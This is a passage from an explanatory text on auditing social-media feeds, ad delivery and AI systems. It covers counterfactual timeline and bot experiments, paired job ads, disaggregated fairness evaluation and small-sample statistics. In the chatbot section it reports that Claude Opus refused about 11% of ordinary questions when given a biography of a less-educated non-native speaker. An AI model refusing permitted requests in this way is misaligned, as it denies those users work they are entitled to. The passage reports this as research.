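They leave open whether their results carry over to random rewards. Real clicks are random, and the calculations for the invented feed avoid this only by using average click rates as rewards. Another open question is what an observer could gain by influencing the learner, as an auditor does by clicking on posts from a test account, instead of only watching it.

The assumption that the reward stays the same is also strong for a commercial platform. X's published multiplier for replies, for instance, more than halved between 2023 and 2026. An auditor who pooled observations from before and after such a change would estimate an objective that the company never used.

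## Experiments that separate the algorithm from the user

What someone sees on a platform depends both on the algorithm and on their own choices. The 2 users in the invented feed see only angry posts because the feed selects posts like the ones they click. On a real platform people also decide whom to follow, which channels to subscribe to and when to stop scrolling. Before inferring an objective from a feed, an auditor has to find out which part of the feed results from the algorithm.

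Auditors often collect evidence through data donation or sock puppets, but neither is sufficient alone. In data donation, users volunteer records of what a platform showed them or what they did there, often through a browser extension. The behaviour is real, but the records don't show what the donors would have seen under another algorithm. Sock puppets are accounts whose behaviour researchers control, but an account that always clicks the first recommendation doesn't act like a real person. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that if such an account ends up watching extreme videos, the recommender isn't necessarily responsible, because a similar person who ignored every recommendation might have watched videos just as extreme. Both methods need a counterfactual comparison,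 in which one factor changes and everything else stays the same.

### Two timelines for the same person

Twitter (now X) let its users choose between a timeline ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological one, which listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. An auditor could collect both timelines for the same person at the same moment, so a difference between them couldn't come from whom that person followed.

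Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the ranked timelines of 806 American Twitter users with the newest tweets from accounts they followed. They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each participant's ranked timeline, behind a screen that kept the participant from reading them. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and reported what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility towards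 the other side.

The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations of the chronological timeline. A value of 0.47 means that the average differs by nearly half the usual spread among chronological tweets.

| Measure | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
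| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last row is the most informative about the objective, because political tweets are where engagement and satisfaction call for different choices. A timeline built to satisfy stated preferences (what people say they want when asked) should not have picked political tweets that readers wanted less than their contacts' latest posts. Twitter's randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. We would expect both results from a system optimised for engagement. They don't rule out an objective that also gave some weight to satisfaction, and readers slightly preferred the ranked selection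 for tweets as a whole.

The ranked timeline left readers feeling more of every emotion in the survey, with anger up by 0.27 standard deviations and happiness by 0.12. The rise in anger contradicted a pre-registered hypothesis that the ranked timeline would make readers happier and less angry. The researchers had expected this on the theory that a company would keep an algorithm that made people want to come back.

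The researchers also built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected.

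The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered a single point in time. A more serious weakness is that the algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in that timeline.

### When the algorithm has changed the baseline

To measure that influence, researchers have to assign people to one feed or the other and wait. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of switching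 the algorithm on and of switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political opinions, which agrees with the results of Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election.

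The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, while those who left it kept following the accounts they already had. After the seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological timelines of people who had used the algorithm with those of people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had used the algorithm, a 60% increase, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points).

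If an increase of 9 points is a 60% rise, the share of conservative posts grew from about 15% to about 24%. Suppose that these users' ranked timeline also contained 24% conservative posts. An auditor who compared their two timelines at the end would find no difference and conclude that the algorithm had no effect, although it had caused the whole rise. Comparing paired timelines measures what ranking adds to the accounts a person follows now, but can miss how earlier ranking changed which accounts they follow.

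In the randomised experiment, the people for whom the researchers switched the algorithm on had earlier switched from X's default algorithmic feed to the chronological one, so they may react differently from other users. The results barely changed when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control.

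### Bots that share a viewing history

YouTube had no chronological version of its recommendations to compare with, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues built a comparison from real people's viewing records. The records came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen tracked between October 2021 and December 2022. Heavy viewers of far-right channels made up only about 1% of the viewing histories, so the researchers included more of them than a random sample would contain.

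Each of the 125 histories in the main experiment was 120 videos long. Four bots, logged in to separate accounts, watched the first 60 videos so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. Of the other three, one instead took the first video in the sidebar each time, one took a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and one took a random video from the homepage's top 15. The researchers repeated most of these runs because YouTube's recommendations vary by chance even between identical accounts.

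They gave each video a partisanship score according to its channel, with zero for the centre and positive numbers for the right, and calculated

preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule-following bot watched

A positive difference for a right-wing viewer means the person went further right than YouTube's recommendations would have taken them. For instance, if the person's videos average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.08, the difference is 0.12.

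The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Each additional far-right video increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty would increase it by 0.04 to 0.06, which is considerable given that the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.08. Another experiment with heavy viewers of far-left channels gave similar results.

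In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing record of a centrist. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar's recommendations looked like those shown to any other centrist viewer. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still offered a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage adjust even more slowly but made no difference to the sidebar. YouTube therefore seems to have used at least two policies, which differed in how long past viewing affected them, and an auditor who had tested only one would have misjudged the other.

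These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was pushing viewers towards the far right for its own sake. If it had been, the bots that followed its recommendations should have gone further right than the people did. But the results fit more than one objective. The recommender may have only predicted what people would watch next, or it may have combined such predictions with a penalty on extreme videos. In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm and said this had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. The experiment took place in early 2023, so it doesn't show what the recommender did before then.

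The main difficulty is that the person's own 60 videos can't be treated as pure "preference", because YouTube had probably recommended some of them. The experiment compares using YouTube as that person did, recommendations included, with following the recommendations blindly. It doesn't show what the person would have watched without recommendations. A bot that picks at random can also make a list of recommendations look milder than it is in use. If 3 of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right, the bot picks one of them 10% of the time, while a viewer who wants far-right videos can pick one every time.

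There are smaller limits too. The panel covered only desktop computers, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and giving each channel a single score hides differences between its videos.

### Pairs of job advertisements

Auditors can test ads in a way they can't test feeds, because anyone can buy an ad and the platform gives the buyer a breakdown of who saw it. The campaign group Global Witness posted real job ads on Facebook without targeting them at men or women. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

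A platform could explain such figures by saying that it shows mechanics' jobs to mechanics, most of whom are men. Or more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more for women's attention. To rule out these explanations, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran two ads at the same time, to the same audience, for jobs that need similar qualifications but that men and women hold in different proportions. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. Qualifications, time of day and rival advertisers should affect both ads alike, so if the Instacart ad still reaches more women, the platform's delivery algorithm is the likely cause.

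The researchers then checked whether the difference was larger than chance would produce:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among those who saw each ad, s is the share for both ads together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views each ad received. A value of Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a skew at the usual 95% level.

In one run on LinkedIn, women accounted for 233 of 474 views of the Domino's ad (49%) and 232 of 426 views of the Instacart ad (54%). The 5-point difference has a standard error of 3.3 points, giving a Z of about 1.6, so chance could easily explain it. Of the nine LinkedIn runs, three for each of three kinds of job, only one crossed the significance threshold, and only narrowly. Every run on Facebook crossed it. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women than the Domino's ad. It also showed an ad for an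 engineering job at Netflix to relatively more women than one at Nvidia, where women held fewer of the technical jobs.

The experiment also changed the objective, which outsiders can seldom do. Facebook let advertisers ask for "conversions", meaning people likely to act on the ad, or for "reach", meaning as many people as possible. When Imana and colleagues switched from conversions to reach, the skew shrank for all three kinds of job but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each. So predicting who would respond probably accounted for part of the skew, but the advertiser's choice of objective didn't account for all of it.

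Meta's auction shows how a small difference in predictions can become a large one in delivery. Every time a user could see an ad, the ads that target that user compete on

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Suppose that a job ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and that Meta's model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click it. Its total value is 0.4 for a man and 0.3 for a woman. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.35 for both, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. A difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates therefore produces an all-male audience, even though the formula doesn't include gender.

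Pairing controls for qualifications but not for interest in the jobs. If women click Instacart's ads more often than Domino's, a system that maximises clicks will produce the same skew as one that has learned a stereotype from old data. The experiment therefore attributes the skew to Facebook's delivery without identifying which goal or prediction caused it. It also depends on finding employers that offer similar jobs but are known to differ in the gender balance of their staff. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the counties where they had targeted men or women. LinkedIn also withheld the location of 31% to 44% of views.

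*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) later extended the design to education. Regulators have also acted on outside tests that were less tightly controlled. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm had reinforced gender stereotypes in job ads and that Meta should have monitored and corrected it, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). The institute accepted that Global Witness's research had established a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

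In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice required Meta to even out who sees housing ads, and Meta later extended the correction to job and credit ads of its own accord. The correction raises or lowers an ad's bids to bring the audience closer to a target mix. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested it by running the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the correction on, and once undeclared. Since Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, they used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product. They measured the skew with the settlement's formula:

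variance = ½ × sum over groups of |target share − actual share|

This is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to hit the target. For the hair product, the researchers estimated the target at 42% Black and 58% White users:

| Hair product ad | Share of Black users | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared, no correction | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Declared as a job or credit ad | 55–60% | 13–18% |
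| Declared as a housing ad | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The correction worked for ads declared as housing but hardly at all for those declared as jobs or credit. An auditor who tested only housing ads and generalised from them would have been wrong about the other two. Across 36 pairs of ads, the correction also reduced the number of people reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by about 12%.

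Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's targets, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. This makes it not very surprising that the corrected ads came out close to the target. The contrast between housing ads and job ads is better evidence because it appears in the raw shares, which don't depend on that estimate. The study also lacks one control from the 2021 experiment. Two copies of the same ad would have competed for the same people, so the researchers sent them to separate audiences, where rival advertisers may have behaved differently.

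### Accounts run by language models

None of these designs shows whether a feed responds to who someone is or to what they do. Older and younger volunteers differ in their habits as well as their ages. Scripted sock puppets usually have the same problem, because researchers write a different script for each type of user they want to imitate.

Morosini and colleagues separated the algorithm's behaviour from the user's by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4o run 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, descriptions of imaginary users based on census data and a survey organisation's typology of American political views, and assigned each persona to 80 accounts. For 20 of these accounts, the details visible to X matched the persona. Another 20 appeared to be in a different place, 20 gave a different age and 20 had a name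 that suggested a different gender. The language model received the same instructions for all 80 accounts, so they all followed the same rule in deciding whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

The quantity they wanted to measure is

Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is an outcome, such as the percentage of political posts in the feed, and E stands for its average. S is the signal available to X, and π is the account's rule of behaviour, which is the same in both terms. Suppose a persona's accounts are shown 40% political posts when the profile gives an age of 25 and 43% when it gives 55. The response to the signal is then 3 percentage points, and a difference in habits can't explain it.

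Accounts that follow the same rule can still produce different clicks. If X shows the "older" accounts different posts on the first day, those accounts will like different posts, and the histories will drift apart. Because Δ includes that drift, it is a good measure of what a user would experience over several weeks, but not of how X reacts to age at any one moment.

The accounts browsed both the algorithmic feed and the chronological one, and the researchers defined Y as the difference between the two. They estimated the average effect of three signals on six kinds of content across all personas, giving 18 effects. Only two were significant at the usual 5% level, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. From the averages alone, an auditor would probably have concluded that X made little use of age, gender or location.

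The results for separate personas differ from the averages. The 14 personas give 252 effects, of which about 13 should pass the 5% test by chance, but 26 did. For each of the six kinds of content, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that every persona's effects were zero. If there are real effects but the averages are close to zero, the effects must partly cancel out. Suppose an older profile adds 4 percentage points of political posts for half the personas and removes 4 for the other half. The average effect is then zero, even though the signal changes every account's feed.

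A system that uses age or gender to predict engagement might produce effects that differ in direction across personas, since the same signal can predict different things about different people. A fixed rule, such as showing older users more toxic posts, would be more likely to push all personas the same way. But the evidence is weak, with only 20 accounts for each persona and condition, and Morosini and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory.

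The biggest weakness is that GPT-4o simulated the users. It may react to posts differently from the voters it was imitating, and its instructions encouraged it to actively engage at least once every five posts. Any resulting bias should largely cancel out in comparisons between accounts with the same persona, but it could change how much toxic content the feed delivers overall. The accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profile details when an account has little history.

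### Why amplification doesn't reveal an objective

Amplification is the percentage by which a kind of post is more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one:

amplification = (share in the algorithmic feed ÷ share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

The two experiments on X found similar political patterns with very different methods. For the real users in the 2023 experiment, posts that the researchers classified as conservative were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3.1% more common. For the language-model accounts in the 2024 experiment, right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common, while the change in left-leaning posts (−6.1%) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common, from a base of only 3.9%. Both experiments predate X's release of its rewritten system in January 2026.

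Evidence that X amplified conservative or toxic posts does not establish that it optimised for them, because amplification also depends on the supply of posts. The invented feed is trained on clicks, and 2% of the posts it shows are angry. If angry posts make up 1% of what a chronological feed would have shown, the feed amplifies them by 100%. If they make up 5%, the same algorithm with the same objective reduces them by 60%. Amplification also differs between the 98 users who see no angry posts and the other 2, who see nothing else.

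Much of the amplification on X was probably a by-product of ranking by engagement. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm also promoted entertainment (up 21.5%) and political activists (up 27.4%), and it raised the shares of liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points. These results are what we would expect from an algorithm that favours whatever draws reactions, not from one meant to promote conservatives. The researchers also cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company.

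Other findings are harder to interpret. Posts from news organisations were 58.1% less common in the algorithmic feed, which may be because people react less to news or because X had a rule against it. Morosini and colleagues found that X amplified right-leaning posts by 22.3% even for left-leaning personas, which doesn't look like an attempt to give each user what they like. They interpret it as a general tilt in what the algorithm shows. X may have boosted these posts deliberately, or it may have known little about the new accounts and fallen back on posts that were popular with everyone else.

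To decide between such explanations, an auditor would have to compare posts that the system predicts will be equally engaging. In the invented feed, that means finding users who click calm and angry posts equally often, say 12% of the time. A feed that optimises only for clicks would not consistently favour either kind for these users, so if it consistently shows them angry posts, something besides clicks must be affecting the ranking. On X, the same test would require the predictions that the system used to rank each post, which only the company has. Public like counts are a poor substitute, because a post that the algorithm shows to more people gets more likes for that reason alone.

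## How to measure performance group by group

Averages can hide poor performance, just as they may have hidden the effects of age and gender in the experiment with language-model accounts on X. The invented feed's average rating of 3.96 doesn't show how badly the feed serves its small group, so an auditor has to calculate that group's rating separately.

### Definition

A disaggregated evaluation measures a system's performance or behaviour separately for each group instead of as one average. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, define it formally. Let Dₐ be the part of the population that belongs to group *a*, and let *m* be the metric, which can be any rule that turns a set of people and outputs into a number, such as the share of wrong answers. The evaluation estimates

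μₐ = m(Dₐ)

for every group. The standard estimate takes the members of group *a* in the sample and calculates the metric on them alone.

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. A test set contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero.

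Once the auditor has a number for each group, they can subtract one from another, divide one by another, or report the worst. A common choice is the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate at which a system gives a certain output:

gap = P(output | group a) − P(output | group b)

It suits feeds because nobody has to decide what the correct output would have been. For angry posts in the invented feed, the gap between the small group and everyone else is 100 percentage points.

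Differences and ratios between groups' error rates can give different impressions. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the difference is only 9 percentage points, but a non-binary person is ten times as likely to be wrongly rejected.

Testing a system on difficult cases, which *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) discusses as behavioural testing, is a separate exercise. Noisy recordings may show where a speech recogniser fails, but not how often any group encounters those failures. Measuring that requires each group's ordinary mix of recordings, including the easy ones.

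Measuring performance group by group also differs from changing one attribute of a single input, for instance by sending a chatbot the same question under two different names. If the answers differ, the name caused the difference. But real groups differ in what they ask and how they phrase it, so a chatbot could ignore names and still serve one group worse because it handles that group's usual questions badly.

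### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the method famous. The researchers tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split in the middle to separate lighter from darker skin.

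| Error rate | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

People often contrast error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These are the highest rates that any of the programs had for each group, and they come from different companies' programs. The gap for IBM's program alone was slightly larger, at 34.4 percentage points.

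Breaking the results down by skin type or gender alone would have missed much of the problem. IBM's program had an error rate of 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. If the two disadvantages simply added up, the error rate for darker-skinned women would be 0.3 + 6.8 + 11.7 = 18.8%, but it was nearly twice that. For Face++, the same sum gives 5.9%, but the actual rate was 34.5%.

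The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of good quality and who had the widest range of skin types. The pattern was the same. Microsoft's program mislabelled only darker-skinned women, getting 23.8% of them wrong. This is good evidence that image quality wasn't the main cause of the gap. It is weaker evidence that the program makes no mistakes on the other groups, since only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women. A program with a true error rate of 10% would have a 6% chance of getting all 27 right.

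Barocas and colleagues cite follow-up work which found that the three companies addressed the disparities after the results were published. *RISED* (2026) cites that work as evidence that naming companies in public leads them to fix problems. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, ran larger tests on face recognition programs, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Most of the programs performed differently for different demographic groups, according to the institute's announcement, which Price (2019) reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

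### Choices that shape the result

Barocas and colleagues argue that disaggregated evaluations are simple in concept but that their results depend on many choices, including who carries them out. Outsiders may be more credible, but they usually have only black-box access. A company's own staff can test components separately and before release, but they seldom publish their findings. Good design can make up for some of an outsider's disadvantage. Stanford researchers who tested five speech recognisers had Black and white people speak the same words, so the higher error rates for Black speakers were probably due to the component that models sound rather than the one that models which words tend to follow each other.

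The auditor also has to choose the groups. Race and gender matter a great deal in people's lives, but they are social categories whose boundaries vary between countries. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type rather than race partly for this reason, and because people who identify as Black can have very different skin tones. Their results therefore don't directly describe how the programs treat any racial group.

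Choosing test data often means trading realism against control. Existing datasets are cheap but may contain few people from small groups. Records of the system's actual use reflect real conditions but often don't state who belongs to which group. Collecting new data solves both problems but costs much more. The auditor has to check whom any source leaves out. For example, if a face recogniser is tested only on photographs in which another program has already found a face, the test leaves out every face that program missed.

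Other factors can distort a comparison. If everyone with glasses in a test set was photographed in bad light, the results can't show whether glasses or light caused the errors. Using only well-lit photographs would remove that confusion but might hide a real disparity, because bad light affects face detection more for darker-skinned people. Barocas and colleagues recommend testing each group under a range of conditions when an evaluation is meant to settle a question. They regard most well-known evaluations, which didn't do this, as exploratory.

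A test of British police software shows how much a system's measured performance depends on the metric. In 2025 police used a program made by Cognitec to search about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the police's usual setting it returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But a system that rarely misses the right person may still return the wrong one. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the laboratory's false positive rates at a lower setting: 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people was an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

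The difference between the Black and white rates is about 5.5 percentage points, and the ratio is about 138. Ratios are unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's 0.3% for lighter-skinned men was one man out of about 385. One more mistake would have halved the ratio between the worst and best groups while hardly changing the difference. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives several summaries, including the best and worst groups' rates, the ratio between them and the ratio of the worst to the average. It also reports false positives separately from false negatives, which depend much more on the quality of the photograph. The choice of summary can change the conclusion. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that common fairness metrics gave inconsistent assessments of face recognition models.

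Results also apply only to the version and settings tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had replaced part of the tested program in later releases. The Home Office has chosen another company's program, which the laboratory found could search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups.

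### Chatbots and their users

Good performance is harder to define for a chatbot, because people may want different things from the same answer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured preferences directly in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots at once, for at least three turns, then picked the better one or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models.

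Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but not in every group. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so chance must account for some of these differences, but the smaller shifts for ethnicity and politics suggest that it doesn't account for all of the differences by age.

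Companies have since replaced most of these models, but one finding about the method should still hold. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. People who choose their own topics seldom raise one that tests a chatbot's safety, so an auditor would learn very little from similar safety scores across groups.

The study also can't show whether a chatbot treats some users worse than others. Researchers usually test for this by varying what they tell the chatbot about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner who spoke English as a second language, and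 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 hardly ever refused, with or without a biography. The researchers acknowledge that language models wrote most of the biographies and may have produced caricatures.

A larger study by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, casts doubt on conclusions from any single cue of this kind. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They indicated the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question. With the same type of cue, the shifts for Black and white users were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). The shifts from different cues for the same race were less correlated (0.66). In legal advice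 from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and others that they got less favourable ones. An audit that uses only names therefore measures how the model reacts to names, and its results may not hold for Black users whose race is indicated in other ways.

### How many people a group needs

Suppose that a system makes errors for a share *p* of the *n* people an auditor has tested from some group. The usual 95% margin of error is

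margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an error rate of 10% among 50 people, the margin is 8.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, though the formula is only approximate for samples this small. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so the auditor needs about 860 to get it down to 2 points.

Comparing two groups is harder still, since both estimates are uncertain. If the system fails 5 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another, the second group's error rate is twice the first's, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could easily explain it. *Gender Shades* used a large enough sample to avoid this problem for its main result. It included about 271 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for that group has a margin of less than 6 points.

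A random sample of 100 users of the invented feed has about a 13% chance of including no one from the 2% group (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and about a two-thirds chance of including at most two of its members. The auditor would need to sample about 43,000 users at random to reach 860 members of the group.

Groups also shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Five attributes with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 groups. If the less common value of each attribute applies to 20% of people, independently of the others, the smallest group makes up 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the population. A sample of 5,000 would contain one or two of its members. Herlihy and colleagues had this problem with hospital records of diabetes patients, which they divided by race, age and sex into 32 groups. Their sample of 5,000 patients included 620 women over 80, only 6 of whom were Hispanic. Eight of the groups had fewer than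 10 members, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

With samples like these, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether a model for predicting hospital readmission missed high-risk patients more often in some groups, and found no significant variation. But the margins of error were so wide that they concluded the sample was too small to settle the question, not that the model treated the groups equally.

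### False alarms

Auditors who examine many groups will also find differences that are due only to chance. If 32 separate groups of 50 people each all have a true error rate of 10%, the worst group will more likely than not show an error rate of 20% or more. Medical researchers face the same problem when they break down a drug trial by type of patient, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists the tendency to read too much into extreme results among the main difficulties of such analysis.

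Significance tests alone don't remove the problem. At the usual 5% level, 32 independent tests of groups that don't differ produce 1.6 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 81%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A group then counts as different only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the group doesn't really differ) is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many real differences.

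*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with a limit of *k* × 0.05/32, and flags all groups up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0016, 0.0031, 0.0047 and 0.0063, so the auditor flags three groups, whereas Bonferroni's correction would have flagged only one.

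Groups often overlap. For example, a darker-skinned woman belongs to three groups: women, darker-skinned people and darker-skinned women. The results for overlapping groups rise and fall together, which can make corrections that assume independent tests unreliable. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, in large samples, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works for overlapping groups when applied to the paper's p-values, if the outcome is a yes or no, such as right or wrong.

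However, no correction can make up for too little data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares several tests on simulated audits of 1,000 observations in 26 groups. With about 38 observations per group, an auditor can measure a 10% error rate only to within 9.5 percentage points.

### Getting more from small groups

The most direct remedy is oversampling, or recruiting more people from small groups than a random sample would contain. An auditor of the invented feed could recruit 50 users from each group. The average rating in that sample would be 3, so the auditor has to weight the groups by their true sizes to estimate the average for all users: 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.96. Petrova and colleagues similarly recruited groups of roughly equal size and weighted the results to match the census.

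Oversampling costs money, and the auditor has to know who belongs to the group before recruiting them. It also puts more work on people who may already be at a disadvantage. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many disabled people could not record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved systems for people like them. Language models can imitate members of a rare group cheaply, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

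Another approach is to let small groups borrow information from the rest of the sample. A simple version moves each group's result towards the overall average:

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (group's result − average)

Here τ measures how much the true results vary between groups, and σ²/n is the uncertainty of the group's own result. Suppose that the average error rate is 10%, that groups typically differ from it by 5 points (τ = 0.05) and that σ² is 0.09. If the system fails 4 of the 10 people in a group, the factor in square brackets is about 0.22 and the estimate is 16.5%, compared with the observed 40%. If it fails 400 of 1,000, the factor is 0.97 and the estimate is about 39%.

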